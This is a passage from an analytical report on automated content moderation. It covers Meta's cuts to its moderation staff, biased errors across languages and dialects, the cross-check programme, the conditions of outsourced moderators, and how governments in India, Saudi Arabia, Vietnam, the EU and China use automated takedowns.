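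Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper had raised. If so, the cases are evidence against automated bans in general but not against the new language models. They do show that a serious mistake could survive an appeal. The Next Web describes that appeal as automated, which is hard to square with Meta's promise that people make the final decision when it disables an account. (The Oversight Board has since called for human review of difficult cases, as a later section explains.)

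In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems often misread context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Users also found it harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake, even if they knew someone at the company.

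Employees can see things that an outside audit would miss, such as a disbanded team. They are less able to judge an average error rate, because they mostly see the cases that went wrong, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may be biased against the replacement. Their account and Meta's tests could both be true, because a model may err less often than a reviewer while the people who used to correct its errors are gone.

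The layoffs also make it hard to tell whether automation made appeals worse. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta was planning to shrink many teams by 60%, in moderation and elsewhere. Losing staff may have made appeals worse even if the models worked well.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms, according to Infobae (2026). Some other reports attribute all 657 to Meta. The group had counted 210 incidents on Meta in all of 2025, so by Infobae's figure the monthly average on Meta was almost five times as high in 2026.

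This doesn't mean that wrongful removals rose fivefold, because the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it may hear about more as it becomes better known. Not every case was a mistake or the work of AI, either. Meta says that most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules, as Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports. The 514 cases are also a tiny number beside the millions of items that Meta removed every day in 2024, so wrongful removals could have gone up or down without the count showing it.

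The group's figures on appeals are more informative, although they have the same limits. Of 296 cases in which the user reportedly appealed, only 98 had a documented response, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of them. Some users may have received an answer without telling the group, but the cases do show that a number of people with something at stake appealed and had no recorded reply.

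### TikTok's smaller workforce

TikTok cut its EU moderation workforce by about two-fifths between early 2024 and late 2025. Its first accuracy figures in the common EU format cover the second half of 2025, after most of the cuts. No comparable figures exist from before the cuts, so it is unclear whether accuracy improved or declined.

The staff numbers also don't prove that software took over the missing moderators' work, because TikTok was reorganising its language teams at the same time. Later reports may reveal little about the effect of the cuts, since the workforce had stopped shrinking by the first half of 2026.

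## Who gains and who loses power when decisions are automated?

A platform's average error rate can fall while decisions get worse for some of its users. The platform is unlikely to correct this if it employs few people who understand those users and has no commercial reason to please them. Automation also affects the balance of power between celebrities and everyone else, between companies and the people who review posts for them, and between platforms and the public.

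### Same rules, different errors

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets and Israel launched airstrikes on Gaza. Rights groups complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta to commission an independent review of its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, carried out the review and published its findings in September 2022.

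BSR, which had access to Meta's internal data, found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

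A missing classifier can produce this pattern. Suppose users write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each break the rules. In one language, a classifier removes 60% of the violations and 1% of the harmless posts. The other language has no classifier, and moderators act only on user reports.

| | Classifier | User reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 600 | 200 |
| Violations missed | 400 | 800 |
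| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 990 | 50 |

Speakers of the first language lose about 20 times as many harmless posts as speakers of the second, although both groups behave the same way under the same rules. An equally good classifier for the second language would make their treatment equal and halve the violations missed in that language. But it would also raise that language's wrongful removals to about 990, so the platform would make more mistakes overall.

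Hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis and Jewish Israelis all appeared on Meta's platforms during the crisis. The gap in Hebrew detection therefore probably left Palestinians less protected from abuse while Meta was also removing more of their own posts. Meta also wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and failed to remove some incitement against Israelis. BSR also found that Meta lacked staff with the language skills to recognise antisemitism, especially in smaller European languages.

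The missing classifier was one cause, and Meta's policy on dangerous organisations was another. The policy draws on American lists of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. It made no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government, and Hamas, a listed group, governed Gaza. Someone there who praised a local ministry for repairing a road could therefore break a rule that would rarely affect an Israeli praising a local council.

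In another case, a person made the mistake and software spread it. A contractor's employee, using a US Treasury list to update a list of blocked hashtags, saw an entry for the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa. Many people were using that hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Meta then hid it from search results.

A wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, which made the account harder to find or reduced the reach of its posts. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find, but not when it showed their posts to fewer people. A successful appeal cleared the strike, but users who didn't appeal kept it.

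BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to harm any group. It called the bias unintentional, meaning that policies and processes that looked neutral affected people differently. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". The evidence of unequal effects is much stronger than the evidence of intent, but a company becomes harder to excuse the longer it knowingly leaves an inequality in place.

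The size of the inequality is unknown because Meta had no data on how often people in each country broke its rules, and BSR judged the internal figures too unreliable to publish in detail. The number of cases also rose up to tenfold on peak days, so the results may not apply to ordinary weeks.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Meta was already doing four of these before the review, and its definition of "complete" includes commitments to carry out only part of a recommendation. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gave no measurements. It dropped the recommendation to track hate speech by targeted group, citing a lack of resources.

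### Dialects, slurs and the 98% claim

Similar problems occur within a single language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by models trained on widely used datasets. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the training data. When annotators were told to consider the author's likely dialect or race, they were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive.

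Reclaimed slurs also cause errors, because drag performers, for example, may use words among themselves that would be abusive from a stranger. Thiago Dias Oliva, Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes reported in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021) that Google's Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to many drag queens' accounts than to those of white supremacists. Polite racism can score low because such a model mainly detects coarse language.

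Both studies tested older classifiers. A newer language model might do better, but it would still need information about who is speaking and to whom. Raising the threshold for removing posts leaves up more harmless posts in a dialect, but also more abuse of the people who speak it.

Users of all but the biggest languages often get neither good moderation software nor enough reviewers, as the Twitter audit and the EU staffing figures showed. In 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It found that companies assigned North African moderators posts in Arabic dialects from other regions, a problem BSR had also suspected at Meta.

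Meta replies that its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. This could be a large improvement, because a language model trained on many languages may handle one for which a platform could never collect enough labelled posts. Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram* misreported the figure as 98% of the *languages* used online. A few dozen large languages account for most internet users, so Meta's systems could cover 98% of people and still leave out thousands of small languages.

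With about 6 billion people online, the remaining 2% would be roughly 120 million. Even that may understate the gap, because many Quechua speakers also speak Spanish, and Meta could count them as covered even if its software failed on everything they wrote in Quechua.

Coverage of a language also doesn't show that moderation in it is accurate. Arabic was already covered in 2021, and it was the language in which BSR found more wrongful removals. To show that smaller languages now get fair treatment, Meta would need to publish both kinds of error for each language, and for the main dialects of the largest ones. The common EU reports don't provide these figures, because they cover only official EU languages.

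### Who gets a second look

The Pakistani parliament video stayed online during its extra review because the news outlet was in Meta's cross-check programme. At the time of the Oversight Board's 2022 opinion on the programme, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. If 1% were wrong, that would be a million mistakes a day. If each reviewer handled 800 items a day, a second human review of all 100 million attempts would take at least 125,000 reviewers, so Meta has to ration this protection.

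Meta's cross-check system rations extra review in two ways. When Meta finds that a post from an account on a list may break a rule, the post automatically gets extra review and normally stays up in the meantime. Since late 2021, software has also selected some posts from other users based on their content. These posts make up the vast majority of those in the system, according to Meta's replies to the Oversight Board, but if nobody reviews one within a certain time, the earlier decision stands.

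The programme's size is hard to establish. Hindustan Times' *When PM Modi's reel briefly vanished* reports that documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, put the list at 5.8 million accounts worldwide at one point, and that Meta has not published a newer figure. *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the American list, which includes people, organisations, groups and pages, grew from 13,500 entries in November 2020 to more than 799,000 in August 2025. The global and American figures may count different things, so they don't show what share of the list is American.

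The Board found that Meta could take more than five days, on average, to decide on a post from a listed account. By then much of the post's audience would already have seen it. Meta also had a backlog because it selected more posts for the programme than its reviewers could handle.

The reviewers who handle posts from listed accounts can also apply all of Meta's rules, including exceptions that depend on context. Ordinary moderators often cannot, and an ordinary user's post is much less likely to reach someone who can. Meta replied that it had kept this authority with smaller teams because quality and consistency suffer when more reviewers have it. This is a real constraint, but it also means that a listed account gets more time and more possible defences.

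Meta told the Oversight Board that its cross-check programme served human rights, but the Board concluded that the programme seemed "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". The programme had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but a less clear route for journalists and civil society groups. In terms of the earlier cost model, Meta was acting as if a wrongful removal was a more serious error when the account mattered to its business. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

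The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to prioritize speech that matters for human rights over speech from business partners, and to review it in a separate queue. It also wanted Meta to hide or remove severe violations while they awaited review. Meta agreed to work on the backlog and said it was already removing some extremely severe content before review. It agreed only in part to separate business from human rights, arguing that the two often overlap.

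Meta refused to let people apply for the list or to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that marking them would help attackers choose targets and encourage users to exploit the system. That is a good reason not to mark a dissident journalist's account, but a weak one for government ministries and film stars, who are already known to be important. The Board had proposed compulsory marking only for categories such as state actors, political candidates, media and business partners.

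Some accounts are also protected without any human review. Through what Meta calls "technical corrections", its software skips certain penalties for selected accounts, such as reputable publishers that the spam classifier wrongly flags because they post so often. This is a sensible fix for those publishers, but a small charity that posts as often would benefit only if somebody at Meta noticed its problem.

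Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) argues that the Board's own structure repeats design choices the Board criticises in cross-check. The Board reviews very few disputes, so it also has to choose whose case gets careful attention.

Meta renamed the list-based part of the programme in April 2024, but it still exists. It became an issue in New Mexico's consumer protection case over Meta's public statements about privacy and moderation. The state cited evidence that Meta checked some prominent accounts less strictly than regular users' accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico*. In testimony shown to the jury in September 2026, Zuckerberg disputed that the list contradicted the company's promises to remove violating content without exception, as Salvatore (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of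 Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*. He also said he hadn't seen the list, and he could not say whether Meta had adopted the Board's recommendations.

The jury found nearly 44 million violations of the state's law, and in October the judge set a penalty of $25 billion. Rijo reports that the longest passage of the written judgment concerns cross-check. But the penalty also covers misleading statements about privacy, so it doesn't show how large a penalty unequal moderation alone would bring. Also, the legal problem was what Meta told the public, and a company could avoid that problem by openly admitting that some users get better treatment.

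Prominence also helps after a mistake. When a Facebook reel by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, disappeared during protests over a leaked examination paper, Meta restored it the same day, apologised and agreed to send senior executives to New Delhi to explain. Camille Hanson, the English teacher who lost her business account, got no such response. In June 2026, the Oversight Board said an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

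Platforms have to ration human review to some extent while it costs money, and giving a spam account the same care as a newspaper would be wasteful. But choosing whom to protect matters more as software takes over ordinary decisions. A place on the list of protected accounts adds a little extra care when nearly everyone's posts get some human attention, but it may be the only reliable way to reach a person before a removal takes effect when software decides nearly everything.

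### The people who do the reviewing

Platforms rely on outsourced workers with little power of their own for most of their limited human review. *Time* reported in 2022 that some Facebook moderators working for a contractor, Sama, in Nairobi took home about $1.50 an hour. Daniel Motaung, who lost his job there after trying to organise his colleagues, sued Meta and Sama that year. More than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 over mass dismissals, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in the country.

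The work can cause serious harm. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of these moderators. They had volunteered for assessment in connection with the lawsuit, so this doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but it is still a large number for one workplace.

Some of the work then moved to Ghana. In April 2025, the *Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that base pay for about 150 moderators in Accra started at around £64 a month, and that lawyers were preparing claims over psychological harm. The contractor's owner, Teleperformance, disputed the allegations. A company that can move its reviewing between countries has a strong bargaining position even without automation.

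Workers have won some recognition. In January 2024, a Spanish court found that a Barcelona moderator's mental illness was work-related. In Nairobi, more than 150 moderators and data workers voted in 2023 to form a union, and unions from several countries launched a global alliance of moderators there in April 2025.

Automation can spare reviewers much of this harm. Once a person has judged a gruesome post, software can repeat the decision a thousand times without showing the post to reviewers again. This is probably the strongest argument for automating a job that people already do reasonably well.

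Less drastic tools change what reviewers see. Earlier studies found that showing images in grey or blurring them improved reviewers' mood without reducing their accuracy. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar with text. The system hid the name of the targeted group and used a language model to rewrite insults in milder words. Reviewers could click to see the original.

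Eighty participants acted as moderators for a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. A control group saw the original comments, while the others used one or more features of the system. Those who saw modified text rated the hate as less severe, and many later described the system as a buffer that let them prepare. But they didn't report better moods or less fatigue than the control group. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, and recall was slightly higher for those who saw rewritten insults.

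The tool therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but its benefit to mental health is unproven. A short experiment can't show whether it would help someone who reads hate speech every day for a year, and that person has more to gain. Lower severity ratings could also cause problems on platforms that base penalties on severity.

Full automation ends moderators' exposure to harmful content, but it also eliminates their jobs. Telus, a contractor, announced around 2,000 dismissals in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its moderation work there. In Berlin, TikTok planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people and rely more on AI and outside contractors. The workers went on strike with the union ver.di in July 2025, using the slogan that they had trained TikTok's machines. TikTok could keep moderating during the strike, which shows why automation weakens a union's position, since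 a strike has most force when unreviewed content piles up while workers are away.

Meta's cuts in 2026 left some staff unable to find the colleagues who used to correct mistakes. Reviewers know local slang, political nicknames and recent events, and much of this knowledge never enters a database. If a company dismisses them and its software later misses a new slur, the company may have nobody left who would notice.

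People still have to train and check moderation software. Mediafax reports that Meta's remaining moderators will design, train and evaluate its AI systems. Such jobs could be better than reviewing posts all day, but labelling can expose people to the same disturbing material. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Sama workers in Kenya had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for its chatbot.

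Automation probably reduces the total amount of harmful material that people have to see, because a model can reuse each label many times. Whether workers gain depends on who gets the savings. A platform could spend some of them on shorter shifts, higher pay and long-term treatment for a smaller workforce, but it can automate without doing so, and workers who are easier to replace are less able to demand these benefits.

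### Can outsiders see what the machine does?

Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach argued in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that even well-optimised automation could worsen existing problems with how platforms govern speech. In their view, automation makes an already secretive process harder to understand and audit, and it complicates questions of fairness. It also hides the political nature of decisions about speech, because people stop noticing that a choice was made once a system applies it quietly everywhere.

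Bias is easier to test for in a classifier than in human reviewers. An auditor can give a classifier 5,000 posts, change only the group that each one mentions, and count how often the decision changes. The auditor can repeat the test after every update. Nobody can run this test on 15,000 reviewers, because they get tired, remember earlier cases and behave differently when they know someone is watching.

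Software is easier to audit than people, but only for those its owner allows to audit it. Outside researchers could test Content ID because they could submit music to it, and Bluesky's software because they could read its rules. Outsiders can do neither with Meta's internal classifiers. Meta did give BSR access, but BSR could not publish the detailed figures.

Owners also decide what to measure. In 2021, Meta could not say whether antisemitism on its platforms had increased, because it didn't record which groups hate speech attacked. Language models have since made such labelling cheap. It would cost at most $16,000 in computing per million posts at the prices in the Bluesky study. Meta would also need people to define the categories and check a sample, but computing costs alone can hardly explain why it dropped the idea.

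An audit can also overstate a system's performance if the labels it checks against are poor. Park and colleagues cite research by Gordon and colleagues on a model that had scored 0.95 on a popular toxicity test, where 0.5 is chance. Adjusting for how consistently the annotators judged lowered its score to 0.73.

The second objection, about fairness, is partly about a conflict that automation makes visible. A platform that uses scores has to decide whether fairness means the same threshold for every group, the same share of wrongful removals, or the same protection from abuse. It usually can't achieve all three when groups differ in how often they break the rules or in how accurately the software classifies their posts. Human moderators face the same conflict, but nobody has to write down their thresholds. However, automation applies a bad choice more consistently, while different reviewers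 might at least have made different mistakes.

Better auditing does less to answer the third objection. A test can show whether software correctly applies the ban on praising Hamas, but not whether the ban should cover praise for its work as a government. If Meta announced that the software was 99% accurate, the figure could make a disputed rule look like a solved technical problem. The #AlAqsa block likewise began with a government's classification of an armed group and reached users as a missing search result, with no sign of the political judgement behind it. (How governments use moderation for their own ends is the subject of the next section.)

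Human review could hide political choices just as well as automation. Moderators applied internal guidance that users couldn't read, and BSR recommended that Meta publish the key elements of that guidance. Language models could make moderation more transparent, because they can work from a written policy that a platform could publish for anyone to test and dispute. But the platform would have to publish the actual instructions it gives the model, including any exceptions for favoured accounts.

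Replacing people with software also removes potential witnesses. Software can keep better records than employees can, but a person has to decide to show them to a journalist. The public learned the size of the cross-check list from a former employee's documents, and moderators in Kenya and Ghana described their working conditions. In 2026, employees told reporters that Meta's new systems were misreading posts in languages other than English.

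## Can governments turn automated moderation into censorship?

A government that wants posts removed from a private platform needs the company's staff or software to do it. *State instrumentalisation* is a government's use of a platform's moderation system for its own ends, such as silencing critics. Automation makes this more dangerous because a government can have thousands of posts removed with one order, without any employee agreeing to each removal.

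India shows how quickly governments can turn automated moderation into censorship. In February 2026, its government cut the time platforms have to take down unlawful content from 36 hours to three (Reuters, *India tightens grip on social media with new three-hour takedown rule*, 2026). It also required large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove anything "exactly identical" to content an authority had already declared unlawful. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times the 41,357 of the previous half-year (Vengattil and Kalra, *What is Modi's automated takedown law*). Meta attributes the jump to automated matching rather than more legal requests. If the number of requests stayed the same, each one led on average to about 130 times as many restrictions.

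### How a state gets into the system

Governments can censor most directly by ordering platforms to restrict content. In August 2026, a Saudi regulator passed on a prosecutor's order against 183 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages, which included political satire and reporting by media and civil society groups. According to Meta's *Case studies*, the company removed 92 of them for breaking its own rules and blocked the other 91 within Saudi Arabia.

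Vague offences let governments order the removal of a wider range of content. That same month, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles known for criticising the government, citing laws that included one against "abusing democratic freedoms". Since 2023, police and other agencies in India have been able to send takedown notices for content barred under any law. Software can't determine whether a cartoon threatens a country's sovereignty, and a company that fears punishment has good reason to interpret such an offence broadly.

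Governments can also apply pressure without ordering a removal. Vietnam asked Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based network, so that fewer people would see posts about a traffic incident. Meta left the posts in users' feeds and search results but removed the topics from its trending list in Vietnam to keep Threads available there. In October 2026, India's technology ministry sent Meta an advisory asking it to ensure that feeds did not push users towards a "limited set of narratives". According to *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026), the advisory had no clear legal basis.

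Meta's figures on local-law restrictions leave out some of the removals that governments request, because Meta first checks each request against its own rules and doesn't count what it removes under them. Half of the Saudi accounts therefore don't count as restrictions under Saudi law. Removals under Meta's own rules also usually apply worldwide, so a government can get content removed more widely by reporting a violation of those rules than by citing its own law.

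### What a deadline leaves time for

The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order because, as eucrim explains, lawmakers considered such content most harmful in its first hours. The video of the Christchurch attack spread within hours, which supports this view.

The last column below shows how much time each deadline allows per item if 100 items arrive at once and two qualified reviewers are on duty around the clock. It is the number of reviewers times the deadline, divided by the number of items.

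| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, terrorist content | An authority's order | 1 hour | 1.2 minutes |
| India since February 2026, unlawful content | A court order or official notice | 3 hours | 3.6 minutes |
| Germany's former NetzDG, obviously illegal content | A complaint, usually from a user | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| India before February 2026 | A court order or official notice | 36 hours | 43 minutes |
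| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, intimate images shared without consent | A request from the person shown | 48 hours | 58 minutes |

A company can spend more time on each item by hiring more reviewers. To spend half an hour on each of the 100 items, it would need 50 reviewers on duty under the EU deadline and 17 under India's. But hiring doesn't create time for steps that involve waiting, such as asking the user what a post meant or challenging an order in court before obeying it.

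The laws also differ in who judges the content first. In the EU and India, an official has already called it unlawful, and the platform's review can catch a mistaken or abusive order. Under NetzDG and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the platform may be the first to check the claim. A platform with a day to assess an untested complaint can therefore be more likely to make a mistake than one with an hour to check a well-reasoned order. The TAKE IT DOWN Act limits this risk by covering only intimate images, but it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting.

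As the earlier cost example showed, a heavy penalty alone would not make a platform remove more posts automatically. Suppose a government's penalty raises the cost of a missed violation from 5 to 500, while a wrongful removal still costs 10 and a review 0.5:

- With time for review, software still removes posts automatically only above a probability of 0.95. The platform sends everything between 0.001 and 0.95 to a person.
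- Without time for review, software has to choose. Removing a post is cheaper whenever the probability of a violation is above 10/(10 + 500), or about 0.02.

In the second case, the platform removes posts that are up to 98% likely to be lawful. The penalty discourages it from leaving doubtful posts up, and the deadline takes away the alternative to removal. India's rules also encourage removal. The law firm JSA (2026) explains that they confirm platforms keep their legal immunity when they remove content with automated tools, while a platform can lose that immunity for leaving unlawful content up.

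### Over-removal in Europe

The EU regulation contains several protections against this. An order must explain in detail why the content is terrorist and give its exact web address. Material published for journalism, research or art is exempt, as are polemical views in public debate. Authorities can't oblige platforms to use automated tools. If a platform itself uses technical tools to find terrorist content, the regulation requires safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification. These safeguards cover the platform's own measures and don't give it more time to examine an order.

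If the order comes from another member state, the user or platform has 48 hours to ask the authority in the platform's home country to examine it, and that authority has 72 hours to decide. A wrongly removed post could therefore stay down for five days even if everyone meets the deadlines.

Before the EU terrorist content regulation, EU countries typically ordered removals during criminal proceedings, with a judge or prosecutor involved. Now a police force can be the responsible authority. The Irish police issued one order in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. A platform can easily check each order at that rate, but one small country's figure can't show how many orders are issued across the EU.

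For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed 62 officials, platform employees and outside experts. The report warns of over-removal and finds that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. Interviews can reveal how such errors happen, but not how common they are.

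Germany's experience gives some reason to doubt the worst fear, that platforms will delete everything on request. In their first reports under NetzDG, for the first half of 2018, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each removed fewer than a third of the items people complained about. But many complaints may have been baseless, so many of the posts that did come down could still have been removed wrongly.

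### What India's matching caught

In November 2026, the youth wing of India's opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government over posts that Meta had made unavailable in the country. The posts included a birthday greeting between party workers and a wedding invitation handed to Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. The party argues that the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common.

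Meta says its system restricts "100% identical copies". The software may match more loosely than that, or someone may have ordered the removal of a picture of Gandhi, which the software then found in harmless posts. The party also chose which posts to submit to the court, so those posts don't show how often such mistakes happen.

The legal news service LiveLaw has brought a separate case over three Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. Meta blocked two of them within 15 minutes of upload, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026). That speed suggests that software blocked them. A new report about a court hearing is very unlikely to be an exact copy of something an authority has already banned, though it may contain a banned clip or image. The Delhi High Court will hear both cases on 18 January 2027.

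Automation also makes it hard to tell who is responsible. An official at the technology ministry denied sending the orders and told reporters to "Ask Meta", according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity*. Meta says it is obeying Indian law. Its notices to Congress party members mentioned an automated system and legal requirements but no particular order, and in India Meta doesn't tell users which authority made a request. Users can't effectively challenge an order if they don't know whether it exists.

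India has a blocking procedure with stronger safeguards. Under Section 69A of its Information Technology Act, officials must record their reasons and give the affected person a hearing, and a committee reviews the decisions. Most agencies instead send notices through Sahyog, an online portal the government launched in 2024. The government has admitted that Indian Railways exceeded its legal powers when it sent X a notice through the portal to remove a video of a woman driving on railway tracks.

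Since late 2025, only senior officials may issue these notices, and a more senior official must review them every month. In October 2026, a court cancelled a notice against a news network's Facebook page because the police officer who issued it was too junior and nobody could show that the monthly review had taken place. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or roughly 60,000 a month. One notice can list many addresses, but at that volume reviewers could easily end up approving notices without properly examining them.

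India's rules also require "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools. Sinha argues that their design makes human judgement impossible, but the volume of restrictions alone would not prevent it. Meta's 5.44 million restrictions come to about 30,000 a day. If each moderator handled 700 items a shift, about 43 moderators could look at every match on an average day before the restriction took effect, and about 300 could spend five minutes on each. Meta would need more during surges, but this is a small workforce for its largest market.

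The Indian government itself objects to full automation when it affects official posts. In August 2026, it asked Meta not to remove content based on AI's decision alone, after a post by the prime minister briefly disappeared, according to Business Standard's *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts*. Officials also complained that Meta had removed a government department's post about extraditing "pro-Khalistan" fugitives (supporters of a separate Sikh state), apparently because of that term. One official said a human reviewer could have prevented the error.

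### Lists built for another purpose

Companies also share lists of banned files. The best-known list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. When a member company finds a terrorist image or video, it can add the file's hash to a common database. Other members can compare uploads with the database and decide for themselves how to handle a match. The hashes are *perceptual*, so they can also match slightly altered copies.

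Governments can't add hashes directly. But if a government persuades one member that a video is terrorist propaganda, and that member adds the hash, the video may disappear from other platforms that never received a request. This route for abuse is plausible but not documented. If 20 companies removed every match automatically, the person who made the video would have to appeal to each of them.

The database began with material related to the Islamic State group. GIFCT widened it after the Christchurch attack and later moved to include attackers' manifestos and web addresses. There was a good case for each extension, but the matching works equally well for any file that members agree to ban. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, has called such arrangements "content cartels", and Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned that they could enable censorship across platforms. Human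 rights groups also wrote to GIFCT in 2020 to warn that removing violent footage can destroy evidence of war crimes.

Outsiders can't easily check for misuse, because a hash does not reveal what the picture shows. In 2022, a lawsuit alleged that the subscription site OnlyFans had used GIFCT's hash database to harm competitors by getting their content treated as terrorist material. OnlyFans and Facebook said the claims had no merit. An auditor with access to the original files could have settled the question quickly.

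Indonesia has a much larger automated system for a different purpose. Meta's *Indonesia* reports that the company restricted over 27 million items there in the second half of 2025, nearly all of them for alleged illegal gambling. Only about 24,000 followed reports from the communications ministry, so software found more than a thousand items for each one the ministry reported. These figures are not evidence of political censorship. In March 2026, however, the minister responsible made an unscheduled visit to Meta's Jakarta office, and the ministry then issued a "stern warning" about gambling and fake news together, according to Roya News' *Indonesia Issues "Stern Warning" to Meta Over Spread of Fake News* (2026). A company that already blocks millions of gambling posts automatically will find it harder to argue that it can't do the same for whatever a ministry calls fake news.

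### Keyword filters and human censors in China

The best experimental evidence on how a state divides censorship between software and people comes from China. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites in 2013, including the three largest microblogs. They submitted 1,200 different posts over three rounds, all written by hand.

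Some posts were about *collective action events*, such as a village protest over land that officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about government policies and scandals that had not led to protests. For each event, some posts supported the government and others criticised it. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts and then checked, from computers inside and outside China, which ones appeared and stayed online.

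On 66 of the 100 sites, software automatically held at least some posts for review before publication. It held 40% of all the posts the researchers submitted, and 63% of those, or about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared.

Nevertheless, the software was bad at finding the posts that censors wanted to suppress. Posts about collective action were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than other posts, but automatic holds accounted for only 0.3 points of this difference, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.6. Most filters seemed to match keywords, and words about officials or corruption appear in both praise and criticism. If anything, the filters held slightly more posts that supported the government.

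Human censors made the censorship precise by reading the posts that the filters had held and deciding which to publish. They also read posts that were already online and removed some of them, usually within a day. They targeted posts about protests and crowds, even when the author took the government's side. Praising or criticising the government made no clear difference to a post's chance of being censored.

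King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China, closed to the public, and asked support staff at the company that supplied the software how to comply with the government's requirements. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, the researchers estimated that Chinese social media firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those in government.

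Government-run sites held more posts before publication than private sites did. The researchers think this is because a government employee could lose their job at once for letting a protest post through, while a private company wanted to publish as much as possible to attract users. The degree of automation therefore depended partly on who would be punished for a missed violation, as it does under India's rules.

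The experiment covered only four collective action events, and Chinese censorship may have become less tolerant of criticism since 2013, while the filters have probably changed even more. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently made to help a language model flag sensitive content in China on topics including labour disputes, Taiwan and political satire. One example used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when a tree falls to suggest that power does not last, which a keyword filter would almost certainly miss. It isn't known who built the system or whether anyone used it on a live platform.

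Language models could let governments employ fewer human censors, since a model can check a post for less than two cents. A government that could once afford to suppress only the posts it feared most could also look for much milder criticism.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom, warned in its 2023 report that AI lets governments "enhance and refine online censorship" (Taipei Times, 2023). The report found that at least 21 of the 70 countries it covered had laws requiring or encouraging platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. Because this count combines requirements with encouragement, it would not change if a country tightened its rules as India did, from requiring platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools to requiring them to use the tools.

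### Are people a safeguard?

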